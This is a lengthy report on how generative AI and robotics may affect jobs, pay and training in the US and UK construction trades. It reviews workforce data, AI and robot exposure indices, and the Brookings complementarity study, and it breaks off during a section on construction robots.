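# Generative AI and jobs in the construction trades: employment effects, worker resistance and retraining

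## Construction trades, generative AI and the ways a job can be affected

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or plans from a prompt. Its best-known form is the chatbot that runs on a language model. The construction trades are the skilled manual occupations of the building industry, including electricians, plumbers, carpenters, bricklayers, equipment operators and drywall finishers. This report is about whether a technology that mostly handles text and images can threaten these workers, and whether training is the right answer if they oppose it. Much depends on how building firms hire and pay, because construction jobs differ from the office jobs that most writers on AI and work have in mind.

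### Who works in the trades

The US construction labour force was 12.1 million people in 2024, and 7.1 million of them worked in the trades, according to *Construction Workforce Shifts* (2026), an analysis of census data by the National Association of Home Builders, a trade association. The count includes labourers, first-line supervisors, the self-employed and people looking for work. Payroll statistics, which exclude the self-employed, give a lower figure of 8.33 million jobs in June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction* page. In 2025, employers had about 930,000 labourers, 600,000 electricians and 571,000 carpenters on their payrolls. They paid the median electrician $29.71 an hour and the median labourer $22.80.

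The number of construction tradespeople peaked at 8.5 million in 2006. Their share of the industry's labour force fell from 71% in 2005 to under 59% in 2024, while management grew from 1.2 million people to 2 million. This decline began long before chatbots existed, so anyone who attributes a falling number of carpenters to AI has to account for the older trend first.

The median construction worker was 42 in 2023, a year older than the typical American worker (NAHB, *Median Age of Construction Labor Force Holds at 42*, 2025). More than one in five construction workers are 55 or older, according to the National Precast Concrete Association. Just under 23% were self-employed in 2023, compared with 10% in the economy as a whole (NAHB, *Construction Self-Employment Stable at 23%*, 2025). Immigrants made up 26.3% of the industry's workers in 2024 and one in three of its trades workers. They are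 a majority of drywall installers (57%) and roofers (53%), but a smaller share of workers in trades that require licences and long training, such as electrical work and plumbing (NAHB, *Which States and Construction Trades Depend the Most on Immigrant Workers?*, 2026).

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), 11.1% of construction industry employees were union members in 2025, as were 16.4% of employees in construction and extraction occupations and 5.9% in the private sector as a whole. Both construction rates leave out the self-employed, and including them lowers membership in the industry to roughly 9%. The industry rate rose from 10.3% in 2024, though a missing month of data and a change of industry classification make the two years hard to compare. Labor Notes' *Unions Held the Line in 2025 Membership Numbers* attributes the rise partly to the boom in data-centre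 building and warns that the new members may leave if those jobs do not continue.

The UK industry is smaller and relies more on self-employment. About 2.06 million people worked in it in the third quarter of 2026, 17% fewer than twenty years earlier, and 36% of them were self-employed, according to BCIS's *Latest construction workforce figures* (2026), which draws on official survey data. *Workforce mobility and skills in the UK construction sector 2025* (2026), from the industry's training board, CITB, is a better source on people who work on sites. It is based on interviews with 3,611 site workers, including some site managers. Of these, 59% were direct employees, 33% were self-employed and 7% were agency workers. Workers from another country made up 24% of the sample and 54% of those in London. The sample was fairly young, with 44% aged 34 or under and 6% aged 60 or over, but this does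 not show that British tradespeople are younger than American ones, since the US median age covers office staff too.

The Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026) reports that 12.1% of private-sector employees across all industries belong to a union. Membership is lower in small workplaces and temporary jobs, both of which are common in construction.

### How building firms hire, and why the work was already insecure

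A building project begins with a prime contract between the owner and a main contractor. The main contractor usually subcontracts packages of the work, such as groundworks, electrical work and drywall, to specialist firms. Each firm brings its own workers for the weeks or months that its package lasts, and may subcontract part of it again. When the package is finished, the firm and its workers move to another project if there is one.

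Most of these firms are small. US trade contractors average just over nine workers, according to NAHB. Great Britain had 370,770 registered construction firms and 1.4 million employees in 2024, or fewer than four employees per firm, according to the Office for National Statistics. Firms this small can rarely afford to keep people on between projects, so they hire for the work they have. About 29% of the site workers in CITB's survey had temporary jobs. In the US, construction employers made 1.07 million hires between March and May 2026 and recorded 789,000 separations (people quitting, retiring or losing their jobs), in an industry of 8.3 million workers.

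Construction employment also varies with the weather. Unemployment among US construction workers fell from 6.7% in March 2026 to 3.8% in April, but the seasonally adjusted number of construction jobs barely changed, rising from 8.311 million to 8.314 million. Nearly all of the drop in unemployment therefore came from the end of winter. Someone comparing the two months without seasonal adjustment could wrongly attribute the drop to a new technology.

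The business cycle also affects construction jobs. US residential construction shed a net 48,800 jobs in the year to June 2026, according to NAHB's *Labor Market Cools While Construction Industry Faces Headwinds* (2026). The Associated General Contractors of America, AGC (2026), counted 501,000 unemployed construction workers that June, up from 364,000 a year earlier. In AGC's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 37% of firms had cut their headcount by at least 5% over the past year and 34% had raised it by at least 5%, yet 87% had openings for hourly craft workers. Layoffs and shortages coexist because a framer laid off in one state does not fill an electrician's vacancy in another.

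Subcontracting and self-employment also shift much of the risk to workers. NAHB's economists note that the self-employed share normally rises in a downturn, presumably because builders cut their payrolls. Several large British contractors went into administration in 2024, leaving lost jobs and unpaid invoices. An unpaid invoice affects a self-employed plasterer much as missed wages affect an employee.

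CITB's survey gives some reason not to overstate all this. It found that 65% of respondents had worked in construction more or less continuously, and that the share in direct employment had risen from 48% in 2022. The interviews took place on building sites, so they missed people who had given up or were between jobs. But workers on short contracts can still have steady careers if they keep finding work on new sites.

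A registered apprenticeship combines paid work with instruction, to standards approved by a public authority, and ends in a recognised qualification. An apprentice therefore needs an employer, or a group of employers, with several years of work ahead. In parts of the industry, unions and employers share the cost of training through a joint fund, usually with a contribution for every hour worked. A small firm on its own may hesitate to take on an apprentice. David Crosthwaite, chief economist at BCIS, argues that many businesses may lack the confidence to commit to permanent recruitment and training without a clearer view of future workloads. Only 9% of the workers CITB surveyed were studying for a construction qualification, the lowest share since 2012.

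### Chatbots, robots and older machines

Public argument about "AI in construction" tends to mix technologies that reach different workers in different ways.

People on a construction site use generative AI through a phone, a tablet or the office computer. *Generative AI in the Construction Industry* (Ghimire, Kim and Acharya, 2023), an early review, groups these tools by what they produce: text, images, video or three-dimensional models, or a completed task such as a search. Most text models write one small piece of a word at a time, based on the text that came before. They can therefore write fluently about a contract or a building code, but they cannot do physical work such as lifting plasterboard.

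Physical AI means robots and other machines that run on learned models and are meant to handle varied tasks and places. Such machines could take over manual work directly. Physical AI overlaps with generative AI, since a language model can help turn a spoken instruction into a plan for a robot to follow.

Older single-purpose machines, such as a bench that bends reinforcing bar to a programmed shape, do one task under set conditions and do not learn. They have been removing manual work from sites for generations.

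Confusing AI with automation leads to bad inferences. In *The AI Revolution and the Demand for Labour in the Construction Industry*, Jock Finlayson, chief economist of the Canadian contractors' association ICBA, describes a Statistics Canada study that treats AI as technology for complex, non-routine tasks and automation as the use of machines for simple, routine ones. He reports that qualified tradespeople had relatively low exposure to AI, but about a fifth of those in construction faced a high risk that automation would transform their jobs. AGC's survey asked contractors about "AI and robotics" together. Fifty-one percent expected a positive effect on the industry over five years and 8% a negative one, but it is unclear which technology they had in mind.

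### What tradespeople use generative AI for now

Looking up rules is the best-documented use of generative AI in the trades. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), the federation of construction unions, held focus groups with apprentices and found that many already used AI tools informally to interpret electrical codes and keep up with changing regulations, according to Construction Dive's coverage of an AI training programme that NABTU and Microsoft have set up for the trades. An apprentice who is unsure how many conductors a conduit may hold can describe the installation in ordinary words and get back a rule and an explanation, without knowing which article of the code book to open. But because the models generate the likeliest next words, they can produce a convincing clause that is not in the code or comes from an outdated edition, so somebody still has to check the code book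 before energising the circuit.

Workers and instructors can also use AI to find what has changed in long documents from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, instead of reading them in full. A supervisor could use the result to draft a morning briefing for the crew.

AI's help with preparing quotations may matter more for small firms. When AGC asked contractors where they expected AI to have the most effect within their own companies, 67% named estimating and bidding, 66% document and contract review, and 62% scheduling. Office staff do these tasks in a large company, while a self-employed plumber does them alone, often in the evening.

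Tom Kriger, NABTU's director of research and education, told Construction Dive that "AI can't turn wrenches and it's not going to lay bricks". That is true of chatbots, but it is a much less reliable forecast for physical AI.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Kriger's remark and the quotation tool concern different tasks in the tradesperson's bundle. An electrician reads drawings, checks the code, prices work, orders material, pulls cable, makes connections, tests circuits, traces faults, fills in certificates and teaches an apprentice to do all of this. A new technology can take over some tasks, make the worker faster or better at others, leave many unchanged, and create new ones such as checking a model's answer or supervising a robot.

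Exposure is how far an occupation's tasks or abilities overlap with what a technology can do. Complementarity is how far the technology is likely to raise the value of the worker's labour rather than replace it. Brookings' *The AI durability of built environment careers* rates electricians below average on exposure and above average on complementarity. Neither rating is a forecast of job losses. Displacement, which may follow, is the movement of work from people to machines, whether or not anyone is dismissed.

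It is uncertain how time saved on tasks will affect the number of jobs. Suppose an electrician spends four hours of a 40-hour week on quotations, code questions and forms, and an AI assistant halves this, saving two hours, or 5% of the week. In a firm of nine electricians, that makes 18 hours, less than half of one job, and the electricians would probably go home a little earlier or fit in another small call-out. A contractor with 200 electricians would save 400 hours, equivalent to ten jobs. Whether the firm cuts ten jobs depends on whether lower costs bring in more work and whether it had enough electricians to begin with. A self-employed electrician on a fixed price keeps the two hours, at least until competitors with the same software begin to quote less.

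Past experience suggests that savings in office work may do little for the industry's overall productivity. US construction output per hour fell in 2021 and 2022 and recovered only partly afterwards. In 2024 it was about 6% lower than in 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. NAHB's economists note that the industry hired many more engineers, technicians and managers over the same period, which should have raised productivity. They suspect that permits and compliance took up some of the added effort, and that the shrinking share of craft workers offset some of the gain.

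### Job loss, hours, pay and insecurity

New technology can harm workers in several ways, which need not occur together. Job loss is the most obvious, though it is easy to miss in project-based work. A contractor who needed eight tapers on the last job and needs six on the next doesn't have to dismiss anyone, because he can hire two fewer people.

A cut in hours can hurt a household as much as losing a job, but it leaves the employment count unchanged. Pay may fall if a machine takes over the difficult part of a task and leaves a part that more people can do. For the self-employed, a fall in hours or pay means fewer or lower-paid jobs, which payroll statistics don't record.

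Job insecurity is a worker's own expectation that they may lose their job or have their hours or pay cut. It can be higher or lower than the actual risk. For example, a bricklayer may worry about a robot that never arrives, and an estimator may feel safe in a job that software is about to take over. Winters, insolvencies and short contracts already make construction workers insecure, so any insecurity caused by AI is hard to isolate.

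The kind of training that helps depends on how a job is affected. Upskilling adds skills for a worker's present occupation, as when an electrician learns to check AI-generated advice on the electrical code, and it suits a job whose tasks are changing. Reskilling prepares a worker for a different occupation when the present one is disappearing. Neither helps much if a worker's skills are adequate but their pay rate has dropped because the contractor now has more bargaining power.

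Few British site workers want to change trades. In CITB's survey, 77% wanted to carry on in the same occupation and 6% wanted to switch. Of those who wanted to switch, 68% thought they would need more training or qualifications. Only 2% of all respondents said they would benefit from training in digital skills, but the question was about basic skills, so this is only weak evidence of low demand for AI courses.

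In this report, resistance means any action that slows or blocks a technology, from leaving a tool unused to striking or writing limits into a contract. Expressing worry in a survey does not count, and an electrician who distrusts a chatbot but still uses it is not resisting. A crew that leaves its tablet in the van is resisting, but a training course will change that only if they leave it there because they don't know how to use it.

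## How much of a tradesperson's work language models can do

Economists usually score occupations using O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks, work activities and abilities that make up each occupation, and estimate how much of each list AI could handle. Their scales differ, and published figures for construction include −1.33, 0.07 and 12%. All of these scores put the trades near the bottom, but none is a share of jobs.

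### Scoring abilities, then tasks

Felten, Raj and Seamans published an early index that researchers still use widely. They took ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling, and the 52 human abilities in O\*NET, from oral expression to manual dexterity. They then asked people recruited online whether each application was related to each ability. An ability's score $A_a$ is the sum of its links to the ten applications. An occupation's score is the average over its abilities, giving more weight to abilities that are important to the job ($I_{oa}$) and that the job demands at a high level ($L_{oa}$):

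$$\text{exposure}_o = \frac{\sum_a A_a \, I_{oa} \, L_{oa}}{\sum_a I_{oa} \, L_{oa}}$$

Felten and colleagues then rescaled the results so that the average occupation scores 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, used a version of the index that covers language modelling only. Construction and extraction, the US statistical group that puts the building trades together with miners and drillers, averaged −1.33, the lowest of 22 groups. Computer and mathematical occupations were highest at 1.45. (The same paper puts construction at the top for exposure to robots.)

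The index measures only relatedness, so a job that requires a lot of reading scores high whether or not the software reads well enough to be useful.

Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock looked at tasks instead. For each task in O\*NET, human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 model judged whether a large language model could at least halve the time it takes. Their main rating, β, is 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average β of its tasks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that by this measure computer and mathematical occupations reach 94% and office and administrative jobs 90%. The ratings date from early 2023, so they reflect what seemed feasible when GPT-4 was new.

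### An electrician's week

The example below shows what β measures in a trade. The hours and ratings are illustrative, for an electrician employed 40 hours a week by a small firm.

| Task | Hours | β | Hours × β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cable, fixing conduit and boxes | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Connecting panels, sockets and equipment | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Testing and inspecting circuits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Loading, driving and collecting materials | 2 | 0 | 0 |
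| Showing an apprentice how to do the work | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tracing faults | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Reading drawings and planning the work | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Estimating and quotations | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Certificates, job reports and forms | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Looking up the electrical code | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **40** | | **5.5** |

The weighted average is 5.5 hours out of 40, or about 14%. Documentation and code questions account for 2 of the 5.5 weighted hours, diagnosis for 1.5 and estimating for 1. A model can draft a job report from a few notes without help. Diagnosis and estimating each get a weight of 0.5 because the model needs more information to complete them. It can suggest why a breaker keeps tripping, but it needs meter readings or photographs to go further. To price a job, it needs the quantities from the drawings and the firm's price list.

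An exposure of 14% does not mean that the electrician saves 14% of the week. If a plain chatbot halves the two hours rated 1, the electrician saves one hour a week. If somebody also builds good software that halves the seven hours rated 0.5, the saving rises to 4.5 hours, or 11% of the week. Halving is a generous assumption for fault tracing, since much of that time goes on finding the junction box and getting the cover off.

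The 2025 index from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, accounts for this unevenness within jobs. It sorts occupations into four levels, called gradients, based on the average exposure of their tasks and how much exposure varies from task to task. Occupations in the lowest gradient have a few exposed tasks among many that AI barely affects, while those in the highest, mostly clerical jobs, have nearly every task exposed. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* that a quarter of the world's workers were in occupations with some exposure and 3.3% were in the highest gradient. The ILO expected most of the exposed jobs to change rather than disappear. The electrician's week has the uneven mix of tasks found in the lower gradients, so AI would be more likely to take over some of the paperwork than the whole job.

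### Counting what people use chatbots for

Felten's and Eloundou's indices both rest on judgements about what AI could do. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, looked at what people did with it. They took 200,000 anonymised US conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024 and had a language model match each one to any of 332 work activities in O\*NET. They matched the user's goal and the AI's action separately, because a user who wants to fix a machine may get an explanation from the AI, which is a different activity. For each side, the score of occupation *i* is

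$$a_i = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[f_j \ge 0.0005] \; c_j \, s_j \, w_{ij}$$

An activity *j* counts only if it makes up at least 0.05% of usage ($f_j$). For each activity that counts, the formula multiplies its weight in the occupation ($w_{ij}$) by the share of conversations in which the AI completed the user's task ($c_j$) and the share in which it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity ($s_j$). The published score is the average of the two sides.

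Construction and extraction scored 0.07, against 0.29 for computer and mathematical occupations. Nearly all of the difference comes from coverage, the share of an occupation's work made up of activities that people bring to the chatbot. Coverage was 0.16 in construction and 0.64 in computing. When people did bring construction-related activities, the chatbot completed their task 92% of the time, compared with 86% in computing.

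The construction trades scored 0.07, their helpers 0.06 and their supervisors 0.11. Cement masons, roofers and pile-driver operators were among the forty lowest-scoring occupations in the economy.

A score of 0.07 does not mean that AI can do 7% of the work. Tomlinson and colleagues chose the 0.05% threshold because it spread occupations out well, and they warn that absolute scores depend heavily on it, while the ranking does not. The conversations also don't include users' job titles, so a homeowner who asks how to wire a dimmer switch counts the same as an electrician who does.

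Microsoft researchers later repeated the exercise in *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), classifying 105,000 conversations with the workplace version of Copilot from February 2026. Groups of physical occupations scored 25% or lower and groups of information occupations 40% or higher. These scores are well above the 2024 ones, but the rise is not a reliable measure of progress because the researchers averaged activities directly into broad job families and drew on a different set of users. The gap between desk work and manual work remained. "Handling and moving objects" and "performing general physical activities" make up 23% of all US labour, and people made practically no use of workplace Copilot for either.

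In March 2026, Anthropic published a stricter measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if its β is above zero and Claude's traffic includes enough work-related use of it. Automated use, where the model does the task, gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. Anthropic then averages the task scores for each occupation, weighted by the time each task takes.

If certificates and reports were the only task in the electrician's week that appeared often enough in the data, and people mostly used Claude to help with the drafting, the electrician's observed exposure would be 1.5 hours times one half, divided by 40, or about 2%. If that task also fell below the threshold, the score would be zero, as it is for 30% of US workers. Observed exposure is far below theoretical exposure in office work too. Computer and mathematical jobs have an observed exposure of only 33%, compared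 with the 94% that β implies.

Low observed exposure could mean that models are no help with building tasks, that few electricians have tried them, or that electricians use a different company's chatbot, and the measure can't show which.

### Why the indices agree

In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined five of these measures. Three were theoretical (Felten's, Eloundou's and a related one by Eisfeldt and colleagues), and two were usage data from Microsoft and Anthropic. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the agency ranked every occupation within each source, took the median rank of the theoretical sources and the median of the observed ones, and used a clustering algorithm to sort occupations into four exposure groups from "low" to "very high". NAHB's *AI's Impact on Residential Construction Is Smaller Than You Might Think* (2026)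 reports that 45 of 47 construction-related occupations were low or moderate. Carpenters, labourers, roofers and operating engineers were low. The other two occupations, construction managers and building inspectors, were high.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, compared seven measures of jobs' exposure to AI in February 2026. Nordqvist reports that the measures often differed on the most exposed jobs but consistently showed minimal exposure for plumbers.

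Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to measure exposure in a way that doesn't depend on what current models can do. He scored 19,000 tasks on four features that should make work easier or harder to automate in the long run: how much human performance varies, how much of the skill is tacit, how much training data exists, and how much better the brain's design suits the task than a neural network's does. He started from Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines struggle with physical and perceptual skills that nearly every person has and that evolution had a very long time to refine. Construction was again among the least exposed groups, along with maintenance and agriculture.

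This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests, because the indices share data and methods. All five BLS sources rely on O\*NET. Eloundou, Eisfeldt and Schaal all had language models rate the tasks, and Anthropic's measure includes Eloundou's β. If O\*NET leaves out the hour an electrician spends each evening answering customers, every index leaves it out too. The broad ranking is still very likely right, but it is uncertain how much of the non-manual work language models can do, and how well.

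### Whether the answers are good enough

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested the quality of AI's work directly. They had GPT-4 screen O\*NET's tasks and kept those where it estimated a language model would save at least 10% of the time. They wrote 12,078 concrete assignments from 6,648 of these tasks and had five models from a pool of 41 answer each one. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them. A 7 means the manager could use the answer as it stands, at the minimum acceptable quality.

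Raters gave a score of 7 or more to 68.4% of answers in construction and extraction, compared with 60% across all occupations and 55.6% in computer and mathematical work. They judged only text, on tasks that had already passed the screen, and each assignment contained all the information the model needed. An electrician on a renovation has to find some of that information first, such as what is behind a wall. The higher score therefore doesn't show that language models can do more of a builder's work than a programmer's.

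Sartor and colleagues combined the two stages. They multiplied the share of each group's tasks that passed the screen by the share of answers that raters accepted:

$$\text{share of tasks completed} = \text{addressable share} \times \text{acceptance rate}$$

The result is 12% for construction and extraction and 52% for computer and mathematical occupations. Dividing 12% by the acceptance rate of 68.4% gives an addressable share of about 18% in construction. The same calculation for computing gives about 94%. So the models did well on the construction tasks they received, but few of the trade's tasks were suitable for them. The same pattern appears in Microsoft's data.

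The 12% figure probably overestimates the share of a tradesperson's working time that models can take over. It counts tasks rather than hours, so a form that takes ten minutes a week has the same weight as running cable. Most of the screened tasks also only partly involved text, but an acceptable piece of writing could count as completing the whole task.

Including older models, however, lowers the estimate. The 41 models came out between 2023 and 2025, and the best ones of late 2025 succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with 60% for the whole pool. If the success rate in construction rose by the same ten points, the share of its work that models can do would rise from 12% to about 14%. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030 if progress continues at its recent pace, which they call a fast scenario. Those rates would bring construction's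 share to between 15% and 17%. Even a 100% success rate would raise it to only 18% unless more of the trade's tasks became addressable.

The construction result also rests on only 665 of more than 60,000 ratings. With five models rated per assignment, that is about 133 assignments, spread across trades from roofing to drilling. As tasks got longer, success fell clearly in computing and hardly at all in construction, but the construction estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real decline.

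### Exposure and complementarity in the Brookings study

Brookings, a Washington think tank, rated both exposure and complementarity for what it calls the built environment workforce, which covers 148 occupations and 17.3 million workers. Besides the trades, it includes architects, civil engineers and factory workers who make building materials.

Brookings measured exposure with Felten's index and classed occupations scoring below zero as less exposed. About 14.5 million people, or 83.6% of the workers, are in these occupations. Brookings measured complementarity with an index that Pizzinelli and colleagues published through the International Monetary Fund in 2023, and classed occupations as higher or lower by comparing them with the average for US occupations. The higher group has 73.8% of the workers and includes electricians, pipelayers and heating mechanics. The lower group includes tile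 setters and tapers, who finish the joints between drywall sheets.

From this, Brookings infers that AI will complement the labour of most of these workers who use it, not replace it. This goes further than the index can support. Pizzinelli and colleagues built the index from O\*NET's descriptions of jobs, including how serious a mistake would be, how far the worker is responsible for other people's safety, whether the work is outdoors and how much preparation the job requires. A high score gives reason to expect that employers and regulators will keep a person in charge. This is plausible for an electrician, whose mistakes can start fires. But Brookings' method includes no data on whether electricians use AI, what they use it for, or how it affects their output and pay.

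Complementarity also matters little for low-exposure jobs. In the electrician's week above, AI could complement the nine hours with a β above zero but would leave the other 31 roughly unchanged. Pizzinelli and colleagues used their index mainly to divide highly exposed jobs, such as judges and clerks, into those where AI would probably assist the worker and those where it might replace them. They treated low-exposure jobs as a single group.

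Brookings also ran a statistical test and found that built environment occupations are spread across the exposure and complementarity categories differently from US occupations in general. The test does not measure whether the complementarity index predicts how AI affects workers.

Actual use provides some support for Brookings' view. Tomlinson and colleagues found that, for occupational groups with a lot of physical work, such as installation and repair, people used Copilot more to get help with the related tasks than to hand them over. Nordqvist argues that automating a plumber's quote does not remove the plumber if a trained person still has to make and check the repair. These points concern who does the work and do not show that the tradesperson earns more.

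Brookings' wage comparison has a more serious version of the same weakness. The median wage is $69,491 in the 85 occupations with higher complementarity and $52,400 in the other 63, a gap of 33%. Brookings attributes the gap to familiarity with AI and its use, which it says "tend to result in higher wages", but it measured neither. The higher-paid group includes managers, architects and civil engineers, whose pay reflects their degrees and responsibilities. Since responsibility and preparation also raise an occupation's complementarity score, the index would correlate with pay even if chatbots did not exist.

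The 33 more exposed occupations have a median wage of $100,105, compared with $58,153 for the 115 less exposed ones. By the same reasoning, exposure would be even better for pay than complementarity, which nobody proposes. A fair test would follow workers in one trade over time and compare those who took up AI with similar workers who did not.

### What the measures miss

O\*NET has one list of tasks for each occupation, so an electrician on a large hospital project gets the same score as a self-employed one who also does the office work. Suppose the electrician in the example becomes self-employed and replaces six hours of running cable with two more hours of quotations (β of 0.5), two of messages to customers (β of 1) and two of invoices and bookkeeping (β of 0.5). Exposure rises from 14% to 24%. An apprentice with the same job title who spends the whole week pulling cable has an exposure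 close to zero.

Small firms are also the least likely to have software that connects a model to their price lists and calendar. Mertens and colleagues note that the cost of fitting AI into existing work may limit how much firms use it, especially smaller ones. So a sole trader may have a lot to gain from AI but get only the benefits of a general chatbot.

Many foremen and estimators start out in the trades, and for a tradesperson with bad knees at 50, a desk or supervisory job may be the main way to stay in the industry. These jobs are more exposed to AI than the trades are. Microsoft's score for construction supervisors is about one and a half times that of the trades, and NAHB attributes the high exposure of managers and inspectors to planning, scheduling and compliance work. US statistics class cost estimators with business and financial occupations, which average 0.23 on Microsoft's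 scale. An index of current trade jobs therefore does not show whether AI will reduce the number of jobs that tradespeople move into later.

All five sources behind the BLS categories also treat an occupation's tasks as independent of one another, but on site they are connected. An electrician fitting a socket may find a damaged cable, change the plan, tell the customer and rewrite the quotation, all within half an hour. A model that handles only the quotation may save less time than its β implies, because somebody still has to enter the details of what happened. Task scores also don't capture the effect of errors, such as a mistake in an AI-generated materials list that can hold up a whole crew.

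Finally, the measures predate current models. BLS notes that its theoretical sources reflect what AI could do no later than mid-2023. Tomlinson and colleagues identify an important change since they collected their data, the arrival of agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps using other software. An agent that can read a set of drawings, count the fittings and fill in the firm's own template does what Eloundou's raters assumed would need purpose-built software. If agents could do every such task in the electrician's week, each 0.5 in the table would become 1. Exposure would rise from 14% to about 23% for the employed electrician and reach 38% for the self-employed one. Better language models would still leave the employed electrician with 31 hours of work done by hand, on site or on the road, and only machines that can move around a building and handle materials could take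 over most of that.

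## Robots on building sites and the share of manual work they could take

Sartor and colleagues put construction and extraction at +1.12 on their index of exposure to robots, the highest of 22 job families. The same family scores lowest on the language-model index, at −1.33. The two rankings are nearly opposite across all 22 families, with a rank correlation of −0.93, where −1 would be an exact reversal. Computer and mathematical occupations, the most exposed to language models, score −1.11 for robots. Carpenters might therefore be more exposed to robots than to chatbots, but that depends on what the robotics index measures.

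### How the robotics index works

Sartor and colleagues took 78 academic, industry and standards documents about robots and used a language model to condense them into 16 capabilities, such as grasping, moving over ground, planning a path, sensing by touch and working physically alongside people. A second model then rated how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 O\*NET abilities, from 0 to 4, which makes 832 pairs. The researchers had it answer as a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a safety inspector, five times each, and averaged the 20 ratings. Dividing by four gives a relatedness $X_{ca}$ between 0 and 1 for capability *c* and ability *a*. Each ability then gets a total over all 16 capabilities:

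$$R_a = \sum_{c=1}^{16} X_{ca}$$

The rest of the calculation is the same as in Felten's index, with $R_a$ in place of $A_a$. The final rescaling sets the average occupation's score to 0.

The ability totals explain much of the ranking. Spatial orientation has the highest total, 11.75 out of a possible 16, compared with 7.00 for manual dexterity, 3.51 for static strength (used to lift and carry) and 2.08 for stamina. Occupations that involve steering heavy machines therefore rank high. Pile-driver operators are first of 774 occupations, operators of general construction equipment eighth and paving machine operators tenth. Airline pilots are fourteenth, although airlines still employ them even though autopilots have been in use for decades.

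Pilots rank where they do because the researchers told the model to assume that a robot had the capability in question and to ignore cost, reliability, regulation and whether any current robot could do the work. They therefore call the result an upper bound. It shows where robots could matter if physical AI eventually copes with varied tasks and places, as its developers hope.

The researchers also advise reading the index as a ranking, not a level. Language models tend to put items in the same order as human judges but get the size of the scores wrong, and the researchers' own human survey showed the same pattern. A different model gave a higher average rating (1.23 against 1.05 on the 0–4 scale), yet the two models' occupation scores correlated at 0.98. Rescaling also removes the level, so construction would still score +1.12 if every rating doubled.

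The group ranked most exposed leads by only a small margin. Farming scores 1.07, transport 1.01, production 0.98, and installation and repair 0.92. The −0.93 correlation also partly results from how the indices are built. Both weight the same 52 abilities in the same way, so an index that favours physical abilities will tend to rank jobs in the opposite order from one that favours verbal and analytical abilities.

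For building work, a more serious weakness is that the index adds up capabilities as if they were separate. Fixing a pipe bracket overhead takes balance, reach, grip, touch and judgement at once, and a robot with only four of them cannot do the job. Tight-fitting connections depend on touch, yet it has the least influence on the index. Removing it moves the average occupation by only 0.4 percentile points in the ranking.

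### What existing robots can do

In Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff scored whether current robots can perform each physical task in O\*NET, then weighted the tasks by working time and employment. Physical tasks take up 46% of US working hours, and robots can do 74% of that work under some conditions, or 34% of all working hours.

The phrase "under some conditions" matters for building sites because the 34% includes work that robots can do only in places designed around them, such as an assembly line. The study distinguishes these from fairly orderly places that people share, such as a warehouse, and from unpredictable ones, such as a street. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed, but general repair jobs are not, because robots can do little of that work even in highly controlled surroundings. An electrician who spends the day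 tracing faults in old houses does work much closer to general repair than to warehousing, so it would be a mistake to apply the 74% to the building trades.

Robots also cost much more than people for nearly everything they can do. They are cheaper for 0.3% of job tasks, measured by working time, which is less than 1% of the work they can technically perform. *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (中村, 2026) compares costs for a year of equivalent output, covering purchase and installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. The figures are estimates, not site measurements. Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the scoring and sometimes inferred what robots can do from examples of similar work.

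A robot with cameras can weld, but a person or another machine also has to move large parts into position, climb ladders and inspect the result. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as human labour, according to 최 (2026) in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*.

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff also estimate that each year robots have become technically able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. Since robots still can't do 26% of physical work, that is now about half a percentage point of all physical work a year. Better learned control could make this trend a poor guide, but it gives a baseline for judging claims of a sudden change.

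In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, perhaps within a decade or two. Their estimates were 94% for cement masons, 90% for roofers, 88% for construction labourers and 72% for carpenters, but only 15% for electricians. Twelve years later, US employers still had about 1.5 million labourers and carpenters on their payrolls. This is a reason for caution about such forecasts, although the two decades are not over and Frey and Osborne did not predict job numbers.

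Later scores from the same approach are very different. Barnard's *What are the chances AI will take your construction job?* reproduces figures from a website that follows Frey and Osborne's model. Roofers are down to 32% and carpenters to 18%, while cement masons are at 58%. The scores also have little relation to projected growth. Equipment operators have a risk of 65% and projected growth of 4.6% to 2031, whereas plumbers have a risk of 21% and projected growth of 1.9%. Electricians have the lowest risk on the list, about 5%, and projected growth of 7.1%, but tile and stone setters have a risk of 43% and projected growth of 9%.

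### Bricks, reinforcing bar, drywall and earth

*Where Autonomy Works*, a survey by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, found that most construction robots were specialised machines for single steps such as demolition, bricklaying and surveying. Most published speeds come from the manufacturers and usually cover only the time the machine is running, but a contractor needs to know how many hours the whole crew spends on the finished job.

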